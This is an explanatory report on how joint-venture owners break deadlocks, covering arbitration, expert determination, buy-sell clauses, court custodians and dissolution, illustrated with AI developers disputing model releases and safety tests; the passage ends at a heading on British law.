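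An agreement between Genentech, a large biotechnology company, and its smaller partner Curis first sends disputes to executives. If they fail to agree, according to Law Insider's *Joint Co-Promotion Team Sample Clauses*, "Genentech shall have final decision-making authority". But Genentech still needs the consent of Curis's representatives to approve the first research plan, change the plan or the contract, or settle a dispute in a way that contradicts either. Without these exceptions, Genentech could have used a dispute about the research to rewrite the deal.

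Other agreements divide authority according to who does the work. In a contract between the drug developer Xencor and its manufacturer, BII, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Steering Committee Clause in Contracts*, Xencor's chief executive decides disputes about the product "after good faith consideration of BII's position". This power does not extend to BII's plant or production scheduling there, and Xencor cannot use it to impose extra costs on BII. Another contract in the collection gives the licensee the final decision on operational matters that concern only its own territory.

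Companies may also handle patient safety separately from the ordinary rules on who has the final say. A Bristol Myers Squibb collaboration agreement on Law Insider has a separate section on termination for a "Material Safety Issue". A right to leave is weaker than a right to decide, since the other company may be able to continue alone, but it allows a partner who loses an argument about safety to stop taking part.

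The party with more bargaining power may get the last word even if it knows less about the subject. The Business of Biotechnology describes research finding that alliances signed when biotech companies had trouble raising money elsewhere gave the large drug company more control and were less likely to produce an approved drug. The loss of control may have hurt the projects, but so could the shortage of money.

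Two AI developers that offer a model together could divide authority in the same way, with one deciding disputes about the product and the other disputes about the servers. They would then have to settle which subject a dispute belongs to. A launch date, for instance, is a commercial question, but it also determines how long the safety testing can last. If one company has the last word on commercial matters, it will call the date commercial. Under the contract, any decision that shortens or skips a listed safety test should therefore count as a safety decision, whatever else it affects.

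## Referring the decision to senior executives or an outside arbiter

Two owners who each refuse to give the other the final say on important decisions can still agree in advance to refer a deadlock to someone outside the board. Contracts usually set out stages for doing this, starting with the cheapest.

| Decider | Who appoints | What they can decide | Time | Does it bind? | How to challenge it |
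|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' chief executives | Nobody; they hold the office already | Anything | Days or weeks | Only if they agree | Refuse to agree |
| Mediator | Both sides | Nothing, but can propose a settlement on anything | Weeks | Only if both sides sign | Refuse to sign |
| Expert | Both sides, or an institution they have named | A defined technical or valuation question | Often about a month | Yes, by contract | Narrow grounds, such as answering the wrong question |
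| Arbitrators | Both sides, or an institution they have named | Disputes that the contract covers | Months or years | Yes, and courts enforce it | Narrow grounds, such as bias or an unfair hearing |
| Provisional director | A court | Anything before the board | As long as the court takes | Has one vote, like any director | Ask the court or the shareholders to remove them |

The first stage, a meeting between the owners' chief executives or chairmen, costs almost nothing. According to the Irish law firm MHC, it often settles the matter if it happens before people become entrenched. A quarrel that has occupied the venture's directors for a month may look minor to a chief executive who has other business with the same partner. But if the directors were following their chief executives' instructions, the chief executives will have the same disagreement. An independent company's board can't use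 this stage, because only the shareholders are above it.

Mediation helps most when the deadlock is costing both sides money, because an owner who is content with the status quo can attend every session without agreeing to anything.

### Questions that suit an expert

In expert determination, a specialist gives a binding answer to a defined technical or valuation question. It works well when trained people use similar methods and get similar answers. *Breaking Joint Venture Agreement Deadlocks* (Nadorff and McNeal, 2020) describes a way to value an owner's share with two appraisers, one chosen by each side. Suppose the contract accepts a gap of up to 10%. If the appraisals are $50 million and $54 million, the price is the average, $52 million. If they are $50 million and $80 million, the two appraisers choose a third, whose figure must fall between theirs.

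An expert can also decide whether a technical threshold has been met. Two AI developers might agree not to release any model that completes more than 20% of a fixed set of hacking tasks, and an expert can run the tests and count. Expertise in hacking doesn't settle whether 20% is the right limit, because that depends on how much risk the owners will accept in return for the benefits of a release. If the threshold is vague, the expert also ends up setting the limit rather than just checking it. This is a danger with artificial general intelligence, a milestone that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have an expert panel verify.

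The owners can set the limit themselves when they sign the contract, and leave only the measurement to the expert. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, so the contract should require a yearly review of the limit. It should also state which limit applies if the review ends in deadlock.

Nadorff and McNeal's model clause uses an expert differently, to filter out deadlocks that don't matter. An owner who believes that a failed resolution was essential to the company can ask the expert to confirm it within 30 days. If the expert disagrees, that owner pays the bill and the procedure ends. This would discourage an owner from staging a deadlock as Teller did at EOS. But whether a resolution was essential is partly a business judgement, and the company's auditor, whom they suggest as the expert, may be no better at making it than the directors.

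The clause is also slow. If the owners use all the time allowed, their last meeting before they bid to buy each other out comes 225 days after the failed vote. Nadorff and McNeal chose long periods to give the owners a chance to settle, but they advise drafters to consider shorter ones.

### Arbitrators and provisional directors

Arbitrators are private judges who hear both sides and issue a binding award. They usually decide whether someone broke a contract, so a disagreement about strategy may give them nothing to decide. If the budget needs both owners' consent and one owner refuses, nobody has broken the contract, and the arbitrator has no rule for choosing between two budgets. The contract has to supply that rule, for example by telling the arbitrator to choose the budget that better fits the business plan both owners signed. More than half of the agreements in Ankura's review provided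 for binding arbitration, so drafters probably often overlook this problem.

A California court can appoint a provisional director to break a tie on a company's board. Under section 308 of the Corporations Code (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*), any director, or shareholders with at least a third of the voting power, can apply for the appointment. The applicant must show that the board has an even number of directors, that they are equally divided, and that the split is damaging the business or threatens to. The provisional director can't be a shareholder, a creditor or a close relative of another director, and has a full vote until the deadlock ends, unless the court or a majority of the shares removes them sooner.

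The court can make this appointment regardless of the company's own rules. But the section refers only to boards with an even number of directors, so it doesn't seem to cover a five-member board that ties two to two when one member abstains.

California has a nearly identical rule for charities and other public benefit nonprofits. Under *Corporations Code section 5225* (Public.Law), the applicant must also notify the state's Attorney General, who can join the case or start one. If such a nonprofit controlled an AI developer, the Attorney General could ask for a provisional director even if no board member wanted one.

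A provisional director can vote on strategy and risk, which an expert or arbitrator would struggle to decide. However, the statute requires only that this person be impartial, so someone who has never worked in AI could have the deciding vote on whether to release a model.

### Choosing between two final offers

Critics of arbitration have long suspected that arbitrators split the difference. If they do, each side can gain by exaggerating its position. Suppose two AI developers share servers and disagree about the yearly fee that one owes the other. The payer offers $40 million and the owner of the servers asks for $70 million. An arbitrator who splits the difference awards $55 million, but would have awarded $70 million if the owner had asked for $100 million.

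In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration as a remedy, in which each side submits a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009, *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration*). American baseball has used it for salaries since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for some disputed medical bills since 2022 (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024, *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*).

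Suppose the arbitrator thinks $52 million is the right fee for the servers. The $40 million offer is $12 million away and the $70 million demand is $18 million away, so the arbitrator must pick the offer. The owner of the servers would have won with any demand below $64 million, because it would have been closer to $52 million than the offer was. A demand for $63 million would have brought in $23 million more.

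Neither side knows the arbitrator's figure when it writes its own, so each has to trade a better chance of winning against a smaller prize. If the owner of the servers raises its demand by $1 million, it gains $1 million whenever it wins. But the midpoint between the two offers rises by half a million, and the owner now loses whenever the arbitrator's figure falls in that extra half million. Each such loss costs the whole gap between the offers. The payer faces the same trade-off in reverse. If both sides care only about the average result and have the same expectations about the arbitrator, neither can improve its offer when each has an even chance of winning and

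gap between the offers = 1 / *f*(*m*)

Here *m* is the midpoint of the offers, and *f*(*m*) measures how likely the arbitrator's figure is to fall close to it. If expectations follow a bell curve, the gap between the offers is about 2.5 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, used an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 60, which gives offers of 425 and 575. In the server dispute, an average of 52 and a standard deviation of 6 would give offers of about 44.5 and 59.5. With a standard deviation of 12, they would be about 37 and 67.

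Final-offer arbitration moderates the two sides' offers but does not make them converge, and the offers stay further apart when the sides know less about the arbitrator. Dickinson also tested a hybrid form of arbitration that in theory should make the offers converge. In the laboratory it produced more disputes than either standard form, possibly because each side was too optimistic about how the arbitrator would decide.

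Final-offer arbitration suits disputes over fees better than disputes over safety plans. If one developer proposes testing a model for two days and another proposes two years, the arbitrator has to choose one even if both are unreasonable. Iowa has used a version for public employees in which a neutral fact-finder first recommends an outcome, and the arbitrator can choose that instead of either side's offer. This would help in a safety dispute, where a technical expert could supply the third option.

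### Whether an available arbiter discourages settlement

People may bargain less seriously if they know somebody else will decide for them. MHC suggests that some partners may prefer a contract with no solution to deadlock, so that they have to find one themselves.

*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) tested the effect of arbitration in a laboratory. Pairs of people bargained over a sum of money within a time limit. In the first rounds there was no arbitrator, and pairs that failed to agree got nothing. In later rounds a simulated arbitrator settled any dispute using a "fair" award drawn at random. The experimenters drew these awards from the same distribution for conventional and final-offer arbitration so that they could compare the two.

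Disputes were much rarer without an arbitrator. They were also rarer under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration, although Stevens had designed the latter to encourage settlement. Dorobiala and colleagues put the difference at 10 percentage points. When conventional awards were less predictable, fewer pairs took their dispute to the arbitrator.

Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, ran a similar experiment with 50 pairs, half of them with a conventional arbitrator. Each pair divided 100 chips twelve times. Without an arbitrator, a pair that disagreed lost all 100 chips. With one, each side in a dispute received 45 on average, so the pair lost about 10.

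| Rounds | Disputes without arbitrator | Disputes with arbitrator | Average chips lost per round without | Average chips lost per round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 18% | 37% | 18 | 3.7 |
| 7–12 | 7% | 22% | 7 | 2.2 |

Arbitration did discourage settlement. It doubled the dispute rate in the early rounds and tripled it in the later ones, because pairs with an arbitrator learned more slowly to settle by themselves. These pairs still lost far fewer chips, since each dispute did much less damage. Real arbitrators charge fees and take months, which would shrink this advantage. A drafter should compare the fees and delay of arbitration with the damage from a deadlock, and not look only at how often people would call the arbiter.

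Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, objected that a random draw doesn't depend on either side's demands, so these experiments can't show whether people exaggerate to influence an arbitrator. Kritikos therefore studied arbitrators who chose their own awards. About 10% of negotiations ended in dispute without arbitration, compared with about a third under conventional arbitration. Final-offer arbitration raised the rate only slightly above 10%, reversing the earlier ranking.

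The timing of the offers may also matter. Dorobiala and colleagues found that the dispute rate was 15 percentage points higher under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration when the sides submitted their offers after bargaining. When they exchanged offers before bargaining, the rates were about the same. The American Arbitration Association's default rules have the sides exchange offers two weeks before the hearing, and a deadlock clause should leave a similar interval if the decision can wait.

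### Police, firefighters and boards

In 1974 New York State began requiring conventional arbitration when police and firefighters could not agree on a contract with their employers. Kochan and colleagues compared the first three years with a later period.

| | 1974–76 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter negotiations that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Police negotiations that reached an impasse | 74% | 40% |
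| Firefighter contracts settled by an award | 26% | 7% |
| Police contracts settled by an award | 31% | 9% |

Impasses became more common when arbitration began, but in the long run the two sides used arbitration less. The later percentages are approximate because Kochan and colleagues had to estimate the total number of negotiations, which no agency had counted. Some cities continued to rely on arbitration, including Buffalo, which needed an arbitrator for nearly every police and firefighter contract after 1995, perhaps because it was short of money. Currie and Farber, in *Is Arbitration Addictive?*, found no laboratory evidence that using arbitration once makes people more likely to use it again, and only weak evidence among teachers in British Columbia.

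Currie and McConnell (1992), in *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Disputes*, studied 1,005 large public-sector contracts across the United States. Where the law required arbitration of unresolved disputes, arbitrators settled just under 30% of contracts, and strikes were rarer than under any other kind of law. They estimated that arbitrators settled 15 to 23 percentage points more contracts when either side could demand arbitration than when both had to agree to it. A deadlock clause that lets one owner refer the matter alone will probably also send more disputes to the arbiter than one that requires both owners to agree. That seems worth accepting to stop either owner from blocking the referral.

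These findings should apply best to joint venture disputes about money, such as budgets and royalties. Like a city and its police union, the owners expect to negotiate again next year, and they can settle on a figure between their two positions. A vote on releasing an AI model may allow no compromise, and an arbitrator has nothing like a neighbouring city's pay scale to use as a comparison. The laboratory pairs were anonymous and bargained for small sums, often for minutes at a time, so their exact dispute rates are a poor guide to those of any board.

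In New York, an old labor contract stays in force until there is a new one. Keeping the existing arrangement during a dispute is tolerable for wages, but not when it leaves a dangerous model in public use.

### What goes wrong with referrals

Owners who have not named an arbiter in advance must choose one during the dispute, and the choice may favour whoever has been through the process before. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined about 9,000 disputes between investors and securities firms. Some arbitrators consistently leaned towards the industry, and the firms seemed to know which ones to choose. As with an independent director, the owners should agree on the arbiter and some reserves when they sign, and name an institution that will appoint somebody if none of them is available. Another model is New York's system, in which a state agency supplies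 nine names and the two sides jointly choose the neutral chair from them.

An arbiter may also be unable to understand the question or lack permission to see the evidence. Disputes about AI safety can depend on trade secrets and, if a government is involved, on classified tests. Getting a security clearance can take months. A standing panel solves much of this, because its members can get clearances, sign confidentiality agreements and learn the testing methods before any dispute arises. Many people who know the subject well have worked for an AI developer or own shares in one, so the panel should disclose its members' interests every year. It may be easier to find an experienced arbitrator without such ties and pair that person with a technical adviser.

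The parties can disagree about whether a question is technical enough for the expert, just as owners who each have the final say on certain subjects can disagree about which subject a dispute belongs to. A court could take longer to settle this than the expert would need to answer the original question. The contract should let the expert decide whether the clause applies, within the same deadline as the main question. It also helps to attach the exact questions to the contract, such as "Did the model complete more than 20% of the listed tasks?"

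Finally, the arbiter's answer may come too late. Several arbitration institutions offer emergency arbitrators, who can issue temporary orders before the full tribunal exists. Under the 2023 rules of the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm, an emergency arbitrator has five days to decide after receiving the case. That is very fast by legal standards, but the two developers in the earlier example had only 72 hours to decide whether to take their model offline. They would need to pay their own panel to be on call, with a duty to answer within 24 hours. A panel member might still be unavailable, so the interim rule could require the model to go offline if the deadline passes without an answer.

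## Buy-sell clauses: how one owner buys out the other

An outside arbiter can settle one dispute, but two owners who have fallen out may soon have another. A buy-sell clause instead ends the partnership by having one owner buy out the other at a price the two of them set. Lawyers recommend these clauses so routinely that leaving one out may count as malpractice, according to *Shoot-Out Clauses in Partnerships and Close Corporations* (Fleischer and Schneider, 2012).

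### One price or two sealed bids

Under a one-price clause, owner A sends owner B a written notice naming a single price. B then has a fixed time to choose whether to buy A's share at that price or sell A its own share at the same price. A cannot withdraw the notice. The clause works like having one child cut a cake and the other pick a slice. B can buy cheaply if A's price is too low and sell at a profit if it is too high.

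Under a sealed-bid clause, each owner gives a referee a sealed offer for the other's share, and the higher bidder has to buy. If A offers $50 million for B's half and B offers $60 million for A's, B buys A's half for $60 million. Nadorff and McNeal also describe a version called the "Dutch auction" or "Mexican shoot-out", in which each owner submits the lowest price it would accept for its own share. The owner that named the higher price still buys, but pays the lower price.

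"Texas shoot-out" can mean either clause. Economists usually mean the one-price form. British and Australian lawyers usually mean sealed bids, and so do Nadorff and McNeal, who practise in Texas. Fleischer and Schneider use the name for open bidding, in which the owners take turns raising their offers. A contract should therefore set out the steps rather than rely on the name, and it has to state what happens if B doesn't answer.

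### The best price to name

The cake-cutting argument suggests that A will name an honest price. In fact A can usually do better by shading it.

Suppose two owners each hold half of a company, and each privately knows what the whole company would be worth to it as sole owner. To the other owner, that value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 million. One owner, the proposer, values the whole company at *v* and names a price *p* for it, so a half share costs *p*/2. Both *v* and *p* are in units of $100 million.

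The other owner (the chooser) values the company at *c*. Buying leaves the chooser with *c* − *p*/2, and selling brings in *p*/2, so the chooser buys if *c* is above *p* and sells if it is below. The chance that the chooser sells is therefore *p*. On average the proposer ends up with

*p* × (*v* − *p*/2) + (1 − *p*) × *p*/2 = *pv* + *p*/2 − *p*²

A small increase in *p* changes this amount at the rate *v* + 1/2 − 2*p*. The best price is the one at which that rate is zero:

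*p* = 1/4 + *v*/2

Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, reach the same answer for this case. A proposer who values the company at $80 million should name $65 million. It will probably be the buyer, so a lower price is worth the risk of having to sell at that price. Naming $80 million leaves it with exactly $40 million whatever the chooser does, while naming $65 million leaves it with $42.25 million on average.

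The risk is that the chooser values the company at, say, $70 million and buys out the proposer, even though the proposer would have gotten more value from the company.

| Proposer's valuation | Best price for the whole | Chance that the company goes to the owner who values it less |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25 million | 25% |
| $20 million | $35 million | 15% |
| $50 million | $50 million | 0% |
| $80 million | $65 million | 15% |
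| $100 million | $75 million | 25% |

Averaged over all the valuations a proposer might have, the owner who values the company less ends up with it one time in eight. These mistakes are fairly cheap because they happen only when the two valuations are within $25 million of each other. Across all buyouts, including those without a mistake, the average loss is about $1 million. The higher of the two valuations averages $66.7 million, so the clause wastes about 1.6% of the attainable value.

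The chooser has the better position, so each owner would like the other to propose a price first. An owner who values the company at $80 million can expect $42.25 million as proposer but $55 million as chooser. The proposer never prices the company above $75 million, so this chooser always buys, and pays $25 million on average for the other half.

### Getting the company to the owner who values it more

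In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) asked whether any procedure could always give a company to the partner who values it most, while leaving every partner at least as well off, on average, as if it had kept its share. Earlier work had shown that no procedure can guarantee this when one party owns everything and the other wants to buy. Such a procedure always exists when the partners hold equal shares and their valuations are independent and come from the same distribution. An equal partner doesn't know whether it will buy or sell, so it has less reason to exaggerate in either direction. In the example above, such a procedure exists if the larger owner holds at most about 79%.

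Their solution is a form of sealed bidding, and they noted that the one-price clause works less well. When shares are equal, simpler sealed bids also work. In the example, if the winner pays its own bid, an owner should bid two thirds of its valuation, or about $53 million for an owner with a valuation of $80 million. If the winner pays the loser's bid, the same owner should bid about $87 million, because a high losing bid raises the price it receives. Bids differ from valuations in both cases, but both owners follow the same rule, so the one with the higher valuation still wins.

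*Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (de Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2006) restates a 1992 result by the economist Preston McAfee on how a one-price clause can give the company to the owner who values it less. Proposers name a price below their own valuation if that valuation is above the median of the possible valuations, and above it if their valuation is below the median. The company can go to the wrong owner only if both valuations are on the same side of the median and the owner whose valuation is further from the median proposes. Suppose the owners value the company at $80 million and $70 million, both above the median. If the first owner proposes, the price is $65 million and the second buys, even though the first values the company more. If the second proposes, the price is $60 million and the first buys.

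De Frutos and Kittsteiner's remedy is to let the owners bargain over who names the price. In their model, the owners bid for the right to choose whether to buy or sell at that price. The bids rise until one owner drops out. That owner receives the final bid and must name the price. Owners with middling valuations gain least from choosing, so they drop out first. In the example, the $70 million owner drops out, by their formula, when the bidding reaches $7.5 million. It now knows that the other owner's valuation is further from the middle than its own, and equally likely to be higher or lower. It therefore no longer gains by naming a price above or below its own valuation, so it names $70 million, and the $80 million owner buys.

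Something like this happened at Cable London, which Comcast UK and Telewest owned equally. Their agreement did not make clear who had to name the price. In August 1998 they agreed that Comcast, or the company taking over its interest, would name it by the end of September 1999. The price was about £428 million, and Telewest chose to buy. Two partners in Ontario, by contrast, went to court over who had to go first. In the model, owners who wait for each other also end up with the right buyer, but the delay leaves both worse off.

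In these models, sealed bids or bargaining do better than a plain one-price clause, but only slightly. Minehart and Neeman (1999), in *Termination and Coordination in Partnerships*, found that sealed bids and one-price clauses both waste little when the partners hold well-chosen shares. Sealed bids were slightly better at picking the right owner, but the one-price clause was usually better at getting partners to cooperate before the split. This second result depends on the likely seller proposing the price, since that partner can then share in the venture's success by naming a high one. Fleischer and Schneider also cite a laboratory study in which the predicted advantage of auctions did not appear.

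### Why owners rarely use the clause

Most contracts allow an owner to name a buy-sell price but don't require it. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) cites a survey by an American association of real estate investment trusts. All 33 respondents had buy-sell clauses in their agreements, and 82% said the clauses were rarely or never used.

Brooks and colleagues argue that an owner often makes more from an ordinary offer than from using the buy-sell clause. Suppose A and B each own half of a company worth $150 million under joint ownership and $250 million under either owner alone, and both know this. A fair buy-sell price leaves each with $125 million. A could instead offer $105 million for B's half. That half is worth only $75 million while the deadlock lasts, so B should accept, leaving A with $145 million. A's offer works because B can't respond by buying A's half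 at the same price.

They tested this with 116 students at the University of Alberta, who bargained in changing pairs over 16 rounds. The company was worth 400 tokens to the pair with a probability of one in four, and 150 otherwise. Sole ownership added 100. One member of each pair made a single offer, at one of six permitted prices, to buy, to sell, or to let the other member choose between buying and selling. The other member had to make that choice if given a buy-sell offer, but could refuse an ordinary offer, in which case the pair stayed in joint ownership and went without the extra 100 tokens.

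| Who knew the company's value | Value under joint ownership | Buy-sell offers | Pairs that stayed in joint ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 6% | 14% |
| Both | 400 | 9% | 16% |
| Only the person receiving the offer | 150 | 16% | 24% |
| Only the person receiving the offer | 400 | 16% | 51% |
| Only the person making the offer | 150 | 38% | 26% |
| Only the person making the offer | 400 | 28% | 39% |

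The theory predicted no buy-sell offers in this setting. This was nearly right when both people knew the company's value, but clearly wrong when only the person making the offer knew it. The theory also predicted that pairs would fail to agree only when an uninformed person made an offer for a company worth 400. Failures were most common in that case but also happened in all the others, partly because some people refused offers that gave them a small share of the gain.

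The students earned about $17 each from the game and had no shared history. Real owners may refuse an unfair offer out of anger, or accept one because the business is losing money every month. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that owners will use a clause just because it is in their contract.

The beer company Carlsberg had a one-price clause in its agreement with Scottish & Newcastle, its partner in the Russian brewer Baltic Beverages, but didn't use it. Instead, in 2007 Carlsberg joined Heineken in a bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle, whose managers suspected that Carlsberg wanted the Russian business cheaply. Scottish & Newcastle went to arbitration but accepted a takeover offer before the tribunal was due to rule.

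Brooks and colleagues conclude that owners with similar abilities and resources should consider making the procedure compulsory. The owners then have to specify in the contract who names the price. In an interview with NY Business Divorce, Landeo and Spier recommended that the owner who knows more about the company should name it. If the less informed owner names the price, the other can buy when the company is worth more than that and sell when it is worth less. They added that it may be hard to know at signing who will be better informed years later. The contract could instead assign the task to whichever owner's nominee is chief executive when the deadlock begins.

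Owners who neither use the clause nor reach a deal may end up in court. The court can order a sale, as a Delaware court did with the translation company TransPerfect.

### Uncertainty about the other owner

So far, the proposer has known the odds of each valuation the chooser might have. Bauch and Riedel studied proposers who are unsure of these odds and prepare for the worst case. Such a proposer can protect itself completely by naming its own valuation, since it then gets half of that valuation whether it buys or sells.

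In their version of the example, the proposer thinks the chooser's valuations could be distributed up to $20 million higher or lower than it had assumed. A proposer that values the company between $30 million and $70 million then names its own valuation as the price. One that values it at $80 million names $75 million instead of $65 million. If the original odds were correct, the company goes to the wrong owner in 4.5% of cases, down from 12.5%.

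Uncertainty therefore leads the proposer to name a more honest price, but it also leaves them with less to gain from starting the procedure. Many lawyers see this as an advantage. Fleischer and Schneider think the clause helps mainly by pushing the owners to resume negotiations before anyone uses it. Its rare use fits that view, but owners might also leave it unused because they find it useless. Nobody seems to have compared how often ventures with and without a buy-sell clause settle their deadlocks.

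### When one owner has less cash

All these results assume that both owners can afford to buy. If one can't, and the other knows it, the one-price clause stops protecting the poorer owner.

Suppose the company is worth $80 million to either owner, so half is worth $40 million. A has plenty of money, but B can raise only $20 million before the deadline. A names a price of $42 million for the whole company. B would like to buy A's half for $21 million but can't raise the money, so it has to sell its own half at that price, which is $19 million less than it is worth. Any price above $40 million for the whole company would force B to sell, so A can base the price on what B can raise rather than on what the company is worth. Sealed bids help B only if A doesn't know B's limit, because otherwise A can win by bidding slightly more than $20 million for B's half.

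American courts have disagreed about such offers. Fleischer and Schneider describe a 1976 Texas case in which the court undid a sale after one partner gave false information about the business and made a low offer knowing the other could not pay. In 1995 a federal court in Minnesota found no breach of duty in a bid clearly below market value, because the agreement allowed it. A drafter should assume that the contract is the poorer owner's main protection.

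The simplest fix is to give B more time to raise the money. Fleischer and Schneider say 30 to 60 days is usual, but time helps only if someone will lend to B. The contract can also let B bring in an outside investor to buy A's half.

Payment in instalments helps B more. If the buyer pays half at closing and the rest over several years, B's $20 million is enough to buy a half share costing up to $40 million. A then can't shut B out by naming a price that values the business below its full $80 million. A would in effect be lending B the rest, so A would want security, such as a right to take the shares back if B misses a payment.

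A floor price limits the damage without requiring B to find any money. If the price can't fall below 90% of an annual independent valuation, and the latest valuation is $80 million, B gets at least $36 million for its half. But an AI company's valuation could be badly out of date within months. If the company has since lost half its value, A would have to offer far more than B's half is worth, so it probably won't start the procedure.

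Fleischer and Schneider describe a harsher method called the deterrent approach. An agreed procedure fixes a fair value, and the owner who did not start the process can buy at a discount or sell at a premium of, say, 20%. If A starts the process, B could buy A's half for $32 million or sell its own for $48 million. This protects B well, but ending the partnership costs A $8 million, even if it would be best for both.

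Nadorff and McNeal would add a milder step, which they call a "Texas Shout-out", before the sealed bids. After the expert's review and mediation, each owner sends a representative with full authority to settle. The representatives meet at 9 a.m., and if they haven't agreed by 5 p.m., the owners' sealed bids are due by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Both sides therefore negotiate knowing that either could lose the company one business day later. The whole process takes months, which also gives a poorer owner time to look for money.

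### A missed deadline in Texas

In *Crain v. Northern* (2026), the Business Court of Texas applied a one-price clause strictly. Michael Crain and William Northern each owned half of three linked real estate companies. Either could name a price, and the other then had 30 days to choose whether to buy or sell at that price. The clause treated silence as a decision to sell.

In August 2024 Northern offered $1 million for Crain's half of one company, $35,000 for his half of another, and $22,000 plus half the cash for his half of the third. Crain did not answer in time. He later missed a mediation, left Northern's cashier's checks uncashed, and sued in June 2025. He argued that Northern had breached his duties by acquiring a country club project for himself, and that the price should have included that project.

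The court found no evidence that the price should have included the project, and held that Crain's complaints did not excuse him from answering the offer. It did not decide whether the project broke the agreements. On January 29, 2026, it ordered him to transfer his shares at the prices offered and to pay $25,772.50 of Northern's legal fees. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Business Court Grants Summary Judgment And Enforces "Texas Shootout" Buy-Sell Clause* (2026) stresses that Northern had followed the notice requirements and deadlines carefully.

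If Crain thought $1 million was too little, the clause let him buy Northern's half for the same price. The clause is meant to work this way, but it does so only if the owner receiving the offer has the cash and replies on time. A safer clause would require a second notice shortly before the deadline, because an owner who doesn't reply can lose their entire stake in the business.

The wording also left a gap, because the 90 days for completing the sale ran from the day Northern received Crain's answer, and Crain never answered. The court settled on December 19, 2024, as the effective date. The period should start when the time for choosing ends, whether or not anybody replies. Even though the court considered the clause clear, Northern waited 17 months from his offer to the order.

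### What a buyout leaves undecided

A buyout determines who owns the company and leaves the disputed decision to the remaining owner. Suppose two AI developers own a joint venture and disagree about releasing a model. One wants to release it and values the company at $80 million, largely because of the income it expects. The other thinks the model is too dangerous and values the company at $50 million. Under a well-designed buy-sell clause, the first developer will buy out the second and release the model.

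Economists would call that outcome efficient, but in these models efficiency means only the company's value to its two owners. Harm to the public counts only as much as an owner would pay to prevent it. The owners could agree at the start that certain duties survive a buyout, such as completing a list of safety tests before any release. The seller would need a continuing right to enforce those duties, since otherwise the buyer could drop them.

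The buyer may also find that the business depends on something the seller supplied. If one developer supplied the model and the other the servers, the contract has to let the buyer keep using what the seller provided, at least until it can find a replacement. If the law bars a foreign owner from holding all the shares, that owner can only sell, so its partner can make a low offer, just as it could to an owner without cash.

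A buyout can also be too slow. The Texas clause allowed 30 days to choose and another 90 to complete the sale, while the two developers with a faulty safeguard had 72 hours. An interim rule would have to cover the model throughout the buyout.

Finally, a buy-sell clause works only if the members own something they can sell. The directors of a nonprofit have votes but no shares, so one half of the board can't buy out the other. Even if the nonprofit controls an AI company, selling that company's shares would not break a tie among the nonprofit's directors. Members of a joint safety body also have only their votes. If two governments on such a body disagreed about a testing standard, a buyout would let the richer one pay the other to leave and then set the standard alone.

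## Dissolution and court-appointed custodians

When no owner can or will buy out the others, the remaining choices are to dissolve the company or ask a court to step in. The owners can write dissolution into their agreement, as the owners of EOS did, so that an agreed event triggers it automatically. Without such a clause, an owner who wants to dissolve usually has to persuade a judge if an equal co-owner objects. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires either a board vote followed by the approval of a majority of the shares, or the written consent of every shareholder.

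A court has more ways to resolve a deadlock than a deadlock clause provides. It may dissolve the company, have the whole business sold, or appoint a custodian to act for the company and keep it running.

### Delaware's two routes

Any shareholder of a Delaware corporation can ask the Court of Chancery for a custodian under section 226, which is in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*. If the directors are deadlocked, the shareholder has to show that:

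- the directors are so divided that the board cannot reach the vote it needs;
- the shareholders cannot end the division; and
- the business is suffering irreparable injury because of it, or is threatened with it.

A court can appoint a custodian without proof of harm if the shareholders hold an election but are too divided to replace directors whose terms have ended. Two equal owners who each vote for their own candidates may meet this test at their next annual meeting.

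A custodian's job is normally to keep the business going, and liquidation is allowed only in special cases or by court order. The Delaware law firm Morris James describes *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, in which the court appointed a custodian for a company near collapse whose six directors had deadlocked.

Section 226 concerns injury to the business. If a board ties over withdrawing a profitable but dangerous AI model, the public may be at risk while the company does well. A shareholder seeking a custodian would have to argue that the model threatens the company too, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. A director who owns no shares can't apply for a custodian.

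Section 273 doesn't require any injury. It applies to a corporation with exactly two shareholders who each own 50%, are engaged in a joint venture, and can't agree on whether to end it. *Chancery Grants Dissolution of 50 50 Joint Venture* (2018), a post on a Delaware litigation blog, calls this a no-fault business divorce. One owner files a petition with a plan for dividing the assets. The two then have three months to agree on a plan and a year from the filing to carry it out. If they miss either deadline, the court may dissolve the company and appoint someone to wind it up. The court can also choose a less drastic remedy. Fox Rothschild's *Joint Venture Dissolution Under Section 273* cites a 2002 case in which the court approved a plan to sell the business as a going concern to either owner.

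The conditions are strict. In August 2025 the court refused to dissolve two evenly split joint ventures, concluding that "the petitioners have more work to do" (*Chancery Explains Nuances of § 273 Dissolution Requirements*, 2025). McCarter & English's *The Limited Applicability of DGCL Section 273 in Dissolution Cases* describes a case in which the court refused to grant a default judgment because it was unclear whether the owners disagreed about dissolving. An owner who plans to file should therefore first propose in writing to end the venture and keep a record of the refusal.

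Owners can also opt out of section 273 in the charter or a written agreement. This makes sense if they have another way to exit, such as a buy-sell clause. Otherwise, opting out leaves them with the harder test in section 226.

### Britain's broader test, and nonprofits

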